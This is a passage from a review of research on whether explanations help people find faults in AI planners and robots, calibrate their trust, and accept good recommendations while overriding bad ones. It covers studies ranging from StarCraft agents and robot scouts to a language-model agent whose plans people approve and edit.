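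A year later, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a group that included Siu, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which learners work through problems themselves. According to the subtitle of their paper, *STL*, the logic is still tricky even when people show their work.

### Searching an agent's reasoning for faults

An explanation can also show people how an agent reached its decision, so they can look for mistakes in the reasoning. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, gave everyone the same explanation and tested whether a set procedure for using it helped them find mistakes. The procedure is based on the after-action review, which the US Army developed for discussing what happened in an exercise, why, and what to do differently.

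The 65 participants had played real-time strategy games but had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II in which two sides send troops at each other along two lanes. At two points in the game, they saw a diagram of the moves the agent had considered, the situations it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known errors. In one, the agent predicted that two soldiers of a certain type would appear, though the only building that makes them could produce only one per round.

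Participants were assigned by coin toss to use the review procedure or work without it. Both groups predicted the agent's next move and then described what it had done. The review group also explained why the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They went through the diagram one row at a time and answered questions about each problem, which they could also label. The other group could search the diagram in any order.

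| Average per participant | With the review procedure (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review group found more errors (p < 0.0001) and had higher precision, though the evidence for higher precision is much weaker (p = 0.046). The procedure seems to have improved the search itself, since precision would probably have fallen if the group had only become quicker to report anything unusual. Precision was low in both groups partly because many people reported the same error more than once.

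On average, the review group found about three times as large a share of the errors. Khanna and colleagues write that the group was almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities.

Every error was visible in the diagram, but the group without the review procedure found the equivalent of less than one error in ten. The group with the procedure still missed more than three quarters of the errors. Most people can therefore fail to find a fault even when an explanation contains all the evidence of it.

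It isn't clear which part of the procedure helped, because the review group answered more questions, searched more systematically and spent more time on both decisions. People whose labels referred to concepts such as "bad prediction" tended to find more errors, but that may be because people who understood the diagram well were better at both labeling and finding errors. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how demanding they found the task, despite the review group's extra work.

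The researchers also told participants that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, whereas an ordinary user may not suspect any. The errors came from the agent's own learning, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in trial runs could hardly ever find the originals.

Finding an error in the agent's predictions is also different from finding a bad decision. The agent can choose the right move for a faulty reason, or lose after reasoning well from incomplete information. To test more directly whether people can judge behaviour, researchers can build a fault into the agent, so that they know what participants should find. *ASQ-IT* (2023) did this by combining an ordinary driving agent with one that prefers the top lane or tries to hit other cars. The study had only 13 participants, divided between a tool for searching the agent's behaviour and a fixed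 summary of it, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference between the two.

### Working out why a plan failed

When a robot stops in the middle of a kitchen, people can see that something is wrong, but they still have to find the cause and fix it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied this problem in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, using a simulated robot that was supposed to move an object, such as a milk carton, from the dining table to the kitchen counter.

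The study randomly divided people without technical training into five groups. One group received no explanation. Another read only which action had failed, for instance that the robot couldn't find the object. The other three also read the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last action that had succeeded (the robot had finished scanning), or both.

People who read both the reason for a failure and the last successful action were best at identifying the cause and choosing a remedy. A helper who reads only the error message "Could not find the object" can't tell whether the object is hidden, too far away or unfamiliar to the robot, and each problem needs a different remedy.

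But the best explanations stated the cause of the failure, much as the explanations in the gripper study stated the verdict. Someone who reads that the milk is hidden from view can move whatever is in front of it without having to diagnose the problem. Das and colleagues also assume that the plan was sound and that the robot knows what went wrong, so their result provides little evidence about failures that the robot misunderstands.

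*ACTER* (2024) tested whether people could diagnose failures once they no longer had explanations. Participants studied ten crashes on a simulated highway, with explanations of how the driving agent could have avoided each one. They then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which earlier action the agent should have changed, and how. A comparison group had learned which action mattered in each training example but not what the agent should have done instead.

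The fuller explanations did not make people better at diagnosing or preventing the new crashes. The researchers suggest that the task was hard because it involved long chains of events, in which the mistake may come several moves before the crash. Participants still reported significantly more confidence in their diagnoses after the fuller explanations (p = 0.03).

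## Whether trust comes to match the planner's reliability

Trust in a planner can rise for no good reason, as confidence did among the people in the crash study, so a study that reports higher trust still has to show that the planner was reliable enough to justify it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, likewise treat trust as an attitude, and tie it to situations in which the person is vulnerable, meaning that they have something to lose. Ines is vulnerable when she sends the delivery robot off with the clinic's last box of medicine. A question about her trust means little if she is only watching the robot move an empty box across the depot, because she loses nothing if it fails.

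People often confuse trust with reliance, trustworthiness and liking. Trustworthiness is a property of the planner and depends on whether its plans work. Liking also differs from trust, since a user may enjoy a robot's cheerful voice and still expect it to get lost. Lee and See call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of help it could have given "disuse".

### Trust in a good planner minus trust in a bad one

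A simple measure of trust calibration is:

calibration = average trust in the reliable system − average trust in the unreliable system

Suppose one planner has a current road map, while another has last year's and often sends the robot towards a closed bridge. Different groups of dispatchers work with each planner and rate their trust in it from 1 to 7.

| What dispatchers receive | Trust in the planner with the current map | Trust in the planner with the old map | Average | Difference |
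|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| A fluent summary of the plan | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The date of the map behind the plan | 5.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

The fluent summary raises both trust ratings by one point, so average trust goes up, but dispatchers are no better at telling the good planner from the bad one. Showing them the map's date lowers average trust but improves calibration. A researcher who tested only the planner with the current map would prefer the summary.

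The difference between trust ratings is a limited measure. Ratings of 7 and 5 give the same difference as ratings of 3 and 1, and nobody can say which rating on a seven-point scale suits a planner that is right 80 per cent of the time. The measure also treats trust as a single judgment about a whole system, although a person may trust the same planner on one road and doubt it on another.

### A scout with a faulty camera

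Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied both a robot's reliability and its explanations, so trust in the more and less reliable robots can be compared for each type of explanation. Participants searched a simulated town with a robot that scanned each building first and said whether it was safe. They then chose whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again. Putting on the gear or taking it off took about 30 seconds, so wearing it everywhere was safe but slow.

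The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process. It estimated the probability of danger using a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, weighed the likely harm to its teammate against the time lost to the gear, and recommended the choice with the higher expected reward. One version of the robot was always right, while the other sometimes called a dangerous building safe because its camera failed to detect gunmen.

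All the robots announced their verdict, and some added one of two kinds of explanation taken from the model. A confidence explanation stated the estimated probability, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." A sensor explanation gave the reading from each of the three sensors.

Either explanation can reveal a mistake, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose half of all buildings contain gunmen. The robot assumes that its camera misses them 10 per cent of the time and correctly shows an empty building as empty 90 per cent of the time. It also assumes that the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 70 per cent of buildings with gunmen and 20 per cent of those without. If the camera shows nobody but the microphone picks up suspicious talk, then:

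probability of gunmen = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28 per cent

The robot might report 72 per cent confidence that the building is safe. If its microphone had picked up a friendly conversation instead, its confidence would be 96 per cent. A teammate can therefore learn to be careful when the robot's confidence is low or when the microphone and camera data conflict.

The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 140 of them. Each person completed three missions, each covering eight buildings, with one of six robots that combined two levels of ability with three explanation conditions. After every mission, they rated the robot's ability from 1 to 7, and the researchers used the average rating as the measure of trust.

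| Measure | Robot | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Always right | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Trust | Faulty camera | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Correct decisions | Always right | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Correct decisions | Faulty camera | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | Always right | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Successful missions | Faulty camera | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

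Both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and mission success when the robot was faulty, but made no significant difference to any measure when the robot was always right.

By the measure above, the explanations made trust less well calibrated. Without them, people trusted the good robot 2.08 points more than the faulty one. The gap was 0.50 with sensor readings and 0.03 with confidence statements, so people given confidence statements trusted a robot that missed gunmen almost as much as one that never made a mistake. The effect of explanations on trust depended on the robot's ability (p < 0.0001).

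### Why trusting the faulty robot more could make sense

The decisions tell a different story from the ratings. The researchers report that the robot was wrong about 16.7 per cent of the time, or one building in six. A decision is correct if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so two equations connect the published averages:

share of advice followed = 5/6 × right advice followed + 1/6 × wrong advice followed

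share of correct decisions = 5/6 × right advice followed + 1/6 × wrong advice rejected

The paper reports both quantities on the left of the equations. People followed the faulty robot 74.2 per cent of the time without explanations, 84.6 per cent with confidence statements and 81.5 per cent with sensor readings. Solving the equations gives approximate rates for each kind of advice.

| Advice from the faulty robot | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
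|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong advice followed | 57% | 28% | 34% |

A later paper from the group gives the robot's accuracy as 80 per cent, which would change these figures by less than 4 points. With either explanation, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. Their overall trust no longer differed between the two robots, but they seem to have become much better at judging which recommendations to trust.

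Anyone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People without explanations were right 72 per cent of the time, and people with confidence statements 92 per cent. A higher rating for the robot that gives confidence statements may therefore be fair, as Wang and colleagues themselves suggest, because a robot that misses gunmen but gives useful warnings that it may be wrong is more helpful than one with the same camera and no warnings.

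However, the rating was supposed to measure trust in the robot's ability, and the explanations didn't fix its camera. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reproduces the group's 13 questions about ability, two of which concern the camera. Someone who gave the lowest possible mark on those two and full marks on the other 11 would average 6.08. The people who worked with the faulty robot and its confidence statements averaged slightly more, 6.15. If the 2016 ratings came from the same 13 questions, many of these people must have rated the camera higher than it deserved.

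### Two rounds of recruitment

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), reports on 202 people. For the six robots that both papers cover, the averages are almost identical, so the papers are not independent evidence. The extra participants worked with a robot whose explanations covered its chemical sensor and camera but not its microphone. When the robot was faulty, trust was 4.28 and 74.0 per cent of decisions were correct, about the same as with no explanation. People had no second source to check the camera against, so they could suspect a mistake without knowing what to do about it.

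Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust only when they help people decide. But the companion paper reports that the study ran in two rounds. The groups with no explanation and with two sensors came first, and the researchers added confidence statements and three sensors after seeing disappointing results. The groups that did badly were therefore all in the first round, and those that did well were all in the second. Random assignment within each round doesn't rule out differences between the rounds.

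With the robot that was always right, people succeeded in 77 per cent of missions without explanations and in 92 to 95 per cent in the later round, although they didn't make better decisions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is large enough that something other than the explanations may also have changed. Such a change would not so easily explain the improvement in decisions, which appeared only with the faulty robot. If the later participants had been more careful, they should have done better with both robots.

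Dropout may also have inflated the success rates of the groups with explanations, because all the incomplete records came from those groups and discouraged participants may have been the most likely to leave. But dropout can't account for the whole effect. In the later round, the researchers assigned 25 people to each robot, and at least 18 remained in every group. Even if everyone who left had failed every mission, the groups with the faulty robot and a useful explanation would still have succeeded in about two thirds of their missions or more, compared with 52 per cent without explanations.

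### Less trust and more obedience

Two years later, the group ran an experiment in which every participant worked both with and without explanations, so differences between rounds could not affect the result. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) recruited 61 students at an American military college. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission, and it stated its confidence in half the missions.

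| Average per mission | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correct diagnosis of the fault (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

All five differences were significant. When the robot gave no explanation, the students said they distrusted it, but they followed it nine times out of ten. When it stated its confidence, they trusted it more and followed it less. A researcher who measured trust by compliance would have wrongly concluded that stating confidence reduced trust.

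The researchers describe the high compliance as over-trust, which fits poorly with a rating of 2.99. The averages are possible only if the students followed practically every wrong recommendation. Following one meant entering a dangerous building without gear, because the robot had reported the building as safe. Gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, so wearing it in all 15 buildings would have used up the mission's 10-minute limit. The students may have skipped the gear to save time, without trusting the robot much.

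Wang and colleagues also point out that compliance with the robot when it gave explanations was 78.9 per cent, close to its accuracy of 80 per cent. This match proves little, because someone who followed 79 per cent of the recommendations at random would decide correctly only about 67 per cent of the time, and someone who followed all of them would be correct 80 per cent of the time. The students' decisions were correct 85.1 per cent of the time, which is better evidence because it means that they rejected about two thirds of the wrong recommendations.

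The last two rows of the table distinguish trust from understanding. After each mission, the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair. When the robot gave confidence statements, they felt that they understood its decisions better but were less often right about the fault. Perhaps they could use the percentage to decide what to do in each building, so they had no reason to work out why the robot kept making mistakes. The percentage helps someone who has to get through 15 buildings, but not someone who has to send the right part for repair.

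### Explaining what the robot has learned

The robots in these experiments never improved. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) describes a robot that revised its policy after each building. The policy was hard to read, so a program converted it into a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions such as whether the chemical sensor had found anything. The robot explained a recommendation by stating the answers along the path that led to it. It explained what it had learned by comparing the tree before and after an update and saying whether it would give the same recommendation next time.

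Gurney and colleagues analyzed data from 159 participants, who each searched 45 buildings with one of three robots. One robot gave only its verdict, one explained the verdict, and one explained both the verdict and what it had learned. People who received both explanations followed significantly more recommendations and made significantly more correct decisions than either other group. Most of the extra compliance was with advice to enter without gear.

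In this experiment, participants would have done better by following the robot more often. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, report that the robot made five mistakes, two of them deadly. Someone who always obeyed it would have judged 40 of the 45 buildings correctly. The average participant judged 29 correctly, so the main problem was disuse of the robot's advice. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, following the robot less often was associated with better decisions.

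All three robots were equally reliable, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted a less reliable one less. Its result suggests that people value evidence of learning more than a promise to learn. In some of the 2018 missions, the robot admitted its mistakes and promised to improve, but this had no significant effect on trust or decisions. The students worked with each robot for only one mission and never saw one keep its promise.

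### Flight planners and a robot that opens bottles

Studies with professional pilots come closer to the decisions that real users face. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner*, Sadler and colleagues (2016) tested a program that recommends airports when aircraft have to divert. Pilots saw the recommendation alone, with an assessment of its risk, or with both that assessment and the reasons. Their trust rose as they saw more, and they were less inclined to check the recommendation. In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, Lyons and colleagues also found that trust was highest when an emergency landing aid displayed the reasons for its recommendations.

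Both experiments were small, and they compared amounts of explanation rather than levels of reliability. In an emergency, a pilot who checks the recommended airport less saves time if it is a good choice but loses a chance to notice if the program has missed a closed runway, and the trust ratings would be the same in either case.

Trust can also depend on which part of a system people see. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a model of the forces on its hand with a model of the order of the steps. People who saw live displays of its internal decisions trusted it more than people who read a written summary. But the explanation that best promoted trust was not tied to the component that contributed most to the robot's performance. An engineer who chose explanations by their effect on trust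 might therefore show users a component that works well and leave them unaware of failures in the one that matters most to the robot's success.

### What a trust rating picks up

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* tested whether people's ratings of a robot depend only on the robot, using data from the 2016 experiment and the decision-tree study. The robots' readings and mistakes followed a script, so people with the same robot received identical advice and differed only in how they responded. After controlling for the type of robot and how often people followed its advice, Gurney and colleagues found that people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, meaning more concerned for their welfare. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rating about a tenth of a point higher on the seven-point scale.

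*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) examined 105 people who worked with the faulty robot, apparently the same people as in the 2016 study. Trust was highest among those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right. By the third mission, trust had a correlation of 0.54 with correct decisions but only 0.28 with compliance.

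Wang and colleagues infer that trust reflects people's understanding of when the robot is right. If so, explanations that improve this understanding should also help calibrate trust. But people who survive a mission may report more trust because they are in a better mood when they fill in the questionnaire. Both accounts predict the same correlation between trust and success. Researchers could tell them apart by making success depend on chance, for instance by varying the number of dangerous buildings while keeping the robot's accuracy the same.

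A personality questionnaire doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers often ask people beforehand how trusting they are in general, using statements such as "In general, most folks keep their promises." Gurney and colleagues checked whether a popular set of 12 such statements, written for research on online shopping, predicted compliance in three of the group's experiments. It didn't in two of them. In the third, the decision-tree study, people who scored one point higher followed the robot about 5 percentage points less. In all three, whether a person had followed the first recommendation predicted compliance better than the questionnaire did.

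Trust ratings can also depend on when they are collected. In half of the 2018 missions, the robot looked like a dog. After the first mission, students who had worked with the dog-like robot rated their trust in it at 3.58, compared with 4.39 among those who had worked with the wheeled robot. From the second mission onwards, appearance no longer made a significant difference. Had the researchers measured trust only after the first mission, they would have concluded that a dog-like appearance lowers trust. Bhatti (2021), in a thesis on human-machine teams, notes that a questionnaire measures trust at one moment, although trust fluctuates. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, followed the reported trust of 53 people over several weeks, but in a visual search task that involved no planner.

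### When more trust is a success

More trust is a success when people had been rejecting good advice. In the decision-tree study, most people trusted the robot less than it deserved. But if people start accepting plans that don't work, or stop checking in situations where the planner is known to be weak, the added trust is a failure. The result for the faulty scout was mixed, since people used the advice better but overestimated the camera.

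An end-of-study question about whether trust has increased can't distinguish these cases. Suppose Dina, the dispatcher, answers yes. She may have learned that the planner is reliable, enjoyed the explanations, or had an easy morning in which nothing went wrong. Participants in the 2019 map study reported that their trust grew, but this result is ambiguous in the same way because the study's robot never gave anyone a plan that failed, unlike the language-model planners that Chen and colleagues tested.

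*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour such as reliance. For a faulty planner, it would also help to ask people how likely each recommendation is to work before they learn the outcome. If Dina gives the good routes a 90 per cent chance of working and the flooded ones 30 per cent, her trust is well calibrated, even if she rates the planner overall at least as highly as a colleague rates a perfect one.

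## Whether people accept good recommendations and override bad ones

A well-calibrated estimate does little for Dina if she sends the robot down the flooded road anyway. Researchers speak of appropriate reliance when a person accepts the recommendations that are right and overrides the ones that are wrong. Two rates measure it:

acceptance rate = correct recommendations accepted / all correct recommendations

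override rate = incorrect recommendations overridden / all incorrect recommendations

The rates of accepting good recommendations and overriding bad ones both have to be high, since accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a perfect score on one of them. For example, if a planner is right on 90 of 100 recommendations, someone who accepts them all gets every good one right but overrides none of the 10 bad ones.

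| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Bad plans overridden | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |
| Bad plans carried out | 10 | 1 |

Ines never checks anything, but her overall accuracy is the same as Tom's. This is because only a tenth of the plans are bad, so the override rate has little effect on overall accuracy.

If an explanation led Ines to override half of the bad plans, her accuracy would rise by only 5 points. She would lose those points if the explanation also made her reject 5 of the 90 good plans. With a planner that was wrong half the time, Ines would score 50 per cent and Tom 90.

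Experimenters therefore tend to make the system wrong fairly often, which also gives them more bad recommendations to count. But frequent failures put people on their guard, so people may override a planner less often when it seldom fails.

Ines is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking it.

### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

Much of the evidence comes from military research in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles with the help of a program that recommends plans. Researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean how much of the program's reasoning a display shows. Many follow a scheme that Jessie Chen and co-authors proposed in 2014, which distinguishes the program's planned actions, the reasons for them, and their predicted outcomes, including the uncertainty of those predictions. A display explains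 a plan when it shows the reasons as well as the actions.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), every participant used three displays, completing eight missions with each. For every mission, the program recommended a preferred plan and a second choice. The plainest display showed only the plan, such as a friendly boat searching one sector. The next added the reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they suited the conditions. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, for example that fog might affect speed in ways the program couldn't predict.

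The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because the program had not taken into account outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Participants received this kind of information in messages.

Reasons can help in this situation even though they don't include the missing fact. If Ines has read the flood notice and sees only "take the river road", she can't tell whether the planner took the flood into account. If the planner's reasons include distance and charge but not the state of the road, she has grounds to suspect that it didn't.

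*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of early experiments, reports that participants accepted about 76 per cent of the correct plans with the plainest display, 87 per cent when they also saw the reasons, and 89 per cent when they saw the uncertainty as well. Each person judged only five correct plans per display, so on average they accepted about half a plan more with the reasons and a further tenth of a plan with the uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues report that overall performance improved as the display showed more, without increases in response time or workload. Trust also rose, though according to Bhaskara only when the display included uncertainty.

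*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar task, in which a program helps people defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. In a 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues, all three displays gave reasons. The second added how well each plan would probably do on time, fuel and sensor coverage. The third added which information was uncertain and what the program had assumed in its place, such as that a search would end quickly.

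People accepted the most correct plans with the third display and the fewest with the first. Bhaskara notes that the 2016 report gives no statistics for this difference, so it could be due to chance. Since everyone saw reasons, the experiment can't show whether reasons help. It can only suggest that adding forecasts and uncertainty to them helps.

Showing uncertainty has a less consistent effect on attitudes. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, conclude that it may lower trust and make a system seem less usable, whereas in Mercado's experiment it was the only addition that raised trust. A dispatcher who sees a planner's uncertainty may well follow its good advice more often but like the planner less.

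More information can also confuse people. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while a program suggested detours. People made slightly better decisions when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, although the evidence for this was marginal. Adding the time of the fog report did not improve their decisions further. That isn't surprising, because fog reported an hour ago could still be there or could have lifted.

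Explanations failed most clearly in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. People who saw more of the reasoning behind recommendations overrode fewer bad ones and became worse at telling good ones from bad, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024).

### When the mistake is on the screen

Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment with 131 students, a large sample for this field, and reported both how often participants accepted good recommendations and how often they overrode bad ones. In each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain could alter the figures. A program recommended one of the vehicles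 and was right 75 per cent of the time.

For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to each property. For the other half, it also showed the score the program calculated for each vehicle and the conditions it had included. When the program was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or misjudged its effect. An attentive person could see this on the fuller display because the symbol for rain, for example, was missing from the chart or had the wrong number next to it. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so participants who rejected every recommendation with an error would have rejected some good ones.

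| Measure | Weights only | Weights and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Bad recommendations overridden | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

One table in the paper swaps the two acceptance rates. Every difference is significant except the one in the override rate. The fuller display made people quicker and more willing to take good advice, but they still followed more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though they could see the evidence against it. Two earlier experiments from the same laboratory found a similar shift towards agreeing with the program.

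The two rates imply that people chose the better vehicle in about 82.5 per cent of missions with the plainer display and 86.5 per cent with the fuller one. They had chosen it in 83 per cent of the practice missions, which came first and had no recommendations. The program therefore seems to have saved people a couple of seconds with the plainer display without making them more accurate. People might also have improved on their own by the end, in which case even the fuller display helped less than these figures suggest.

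Half of the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. When confidence was high, they accepted more of the good recommendations (91 per cent against 87) and overrode fewer of the bad ones (64 per cent against 74). Overall, they did no better than participants who saw no confidence statements, although it is sensible to rely more on advice that is more often right.

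By contrast, the robot scout's confidence statements helped people reject its wrong advice. One likely reason for the difference is that the scout's teammates couldn't see into a building before they entered it, so the stated confidence gave them information they couldn't get themselves. The students had all the facts about the vehicles on the screen. A study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter also found less automation bias with confidence information, but low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, as some reported doing.

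Tatasciore and colleagues cite several reviews that associate more transparency with better use of automated advice, without slower decisions or a heavier workload. One is the systematic review in van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The thesis similarly reports that, for systems that steer ships clear of collisions, transparency affected people's awareness of the situation and their performance, but not their mental workload. The typical finding therefore agrees with Mercado's rather than with the 2021 experiment. But the use of advice can improve on average while the override rate stays the same, as the students' results show.

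The benefit may also depend on how much the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on controlling an industrial plant. Transparency helped people in the two experiments where the automation handled individual components, but not in the one where it took over whole procedures. A planner that recommends a vehicle and waits for an answer is more like the component-level automation, while an agent that works through a long task by itself is more like the automation that ran whole procedures.

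### Approving and editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can read a language-model agent's plan before it acts. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models now available, and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent had written a correct plan and three for which its plan was flawed.

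The 248 participants were in four groups of about 60. Some could only read the plan, while others could rewrite, add, delete or split its steps. In both conditions, half the participants then watched the agent carry out the plan, and the other half approved or corrected every action. All participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

The results are easiest to interpret for the group that could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions. Plan quality is scored from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as correct.

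| Task | Plan quality | People who trusted the plan | Executions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Check and pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 87 per cent of the correct plans and 86 per cent of the flawed ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart by reading them. He et al. attribute this to the plans' plausibility, since even the flawed ones were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

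The study's measure of calibrated trust has a weakness. The researchers asked people about the outcome but marked their answers against the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as wrong, even though it worked 78 per cent of the time. The Japan plan was sound, so trusting it counted as right, but it almost always failed because the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People's trust didn't match the outcomes either, staying between 79 and 94 per cent while the success rate ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

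Watching the agent work was more informative. In the currency task, only 11 per cent of this group distrusted the plan, but 48 per cent distrusted the result. By then the agent had already made the exchange, which would be too late with real money.

Editing didn't solve the problem. It slightly improved the currency plan, from a quality of 2.0 to about 2.35, but it lowered the three correct plans to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 and also made the repair plan worse. Part of this was unavoidable, because the correct plans already had the top score and couldn't be improved. The researchers also excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans. Only participants who could edit could be excluded this way, so these figures may make editing look slightly better than it was.

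Correcting the agent's actions helped more clearly in the Japan trip task, where it raised the success rate from about 5 to 23 per cent. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups' success rates were between 47 and 56 per cent and did not differ significantly. People who took part in the planning also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident about the plans.

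These participants could see the plan but got no explanation of it. The currency plan had a flaw that an explanation could have exposed. The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, and this plan put both exchanges into a single step, so the second exchange never happened. The step looked correct to a reader because it included both exchanges the task required. The tutorial had covered the rule about steps and actions, but about nine in ten of the people who could have repaired the plan didn't get a correct result.

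A model-difference explanation could have stated the rule at the step where it mattered: "This step will produce one exchange, because each step produces one action." He and colleagues make a similar suggestion, to show the agent's expected action beside each step while people are still editing the plan. Their experiment is good evidence that neither displaying a plan nor letting people edit it is enough, but it provides no evidence about whether an explanation would have helped.

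### When explanations make people check

There are two main accounts of how an explanation affects over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see over-reliance as partly a strategic choice. People accept advice unchecked when checking costs them more than it is likely to gain. In a simple version of this idea, a check is worthwhile if:

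chance that the plan is bad × chance that the check finds the fault × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the planner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check finds 80 per cent of the faults, and a failed delivery delays Dina by 30 minutes. A check then saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average. If she has to look up every road herself, which takes 4 minutes, she does better to accept the plan unchecked. An explanation that lists the roads with the latest report on each might cut the check to 1 minute, which would make it worthwhile. If the planner improves until it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the expected saving drops to about half a minute, and even the 1-minute check takes longer than it saves.

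The other account is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, so they accept a planner's advice more readily when it comes with reasons, whether or not they have examined them. He et al. cite research on fact-checking in which convincing explanations from language models led people to rely on the models when the models were wrong.

| Change | Prediction if people weigh the cost of checking | Prediction if explanations signal competence |
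|---|---|---|
| An explanation makes faults easy to see | People override more bad plans | People accept more plans of both kinds |
| A fluent explanation contains nothing to check | Little changes | People accept more plans of both kinds |
| The stakes go up | People override more bad plans | Little changes |

Vasconcelos and colleagues' own experiments support the first account. Explanations reduced over-reliance, compared with an AI system's answer alone, when the task was hard to do unaided. People over-relied more when the explanations were harder to understand, and less when they could earn a larger bonus. They were also willing to give up some money to work with an AI system whose explanations were easier to follow.

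Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues on unmanned vehicles, which also fits. Participants knew in advance how reliable the program was. A more transparent display helped them override bad advice from the less reliable program, but not from the more reliable one. We would expect this from Dina's sums, because people checking a reliable program rarely find a mistake. The result is uncomfortable because it suggests that explanations will help people catch fewer of the remaining mistakes as planners get better.

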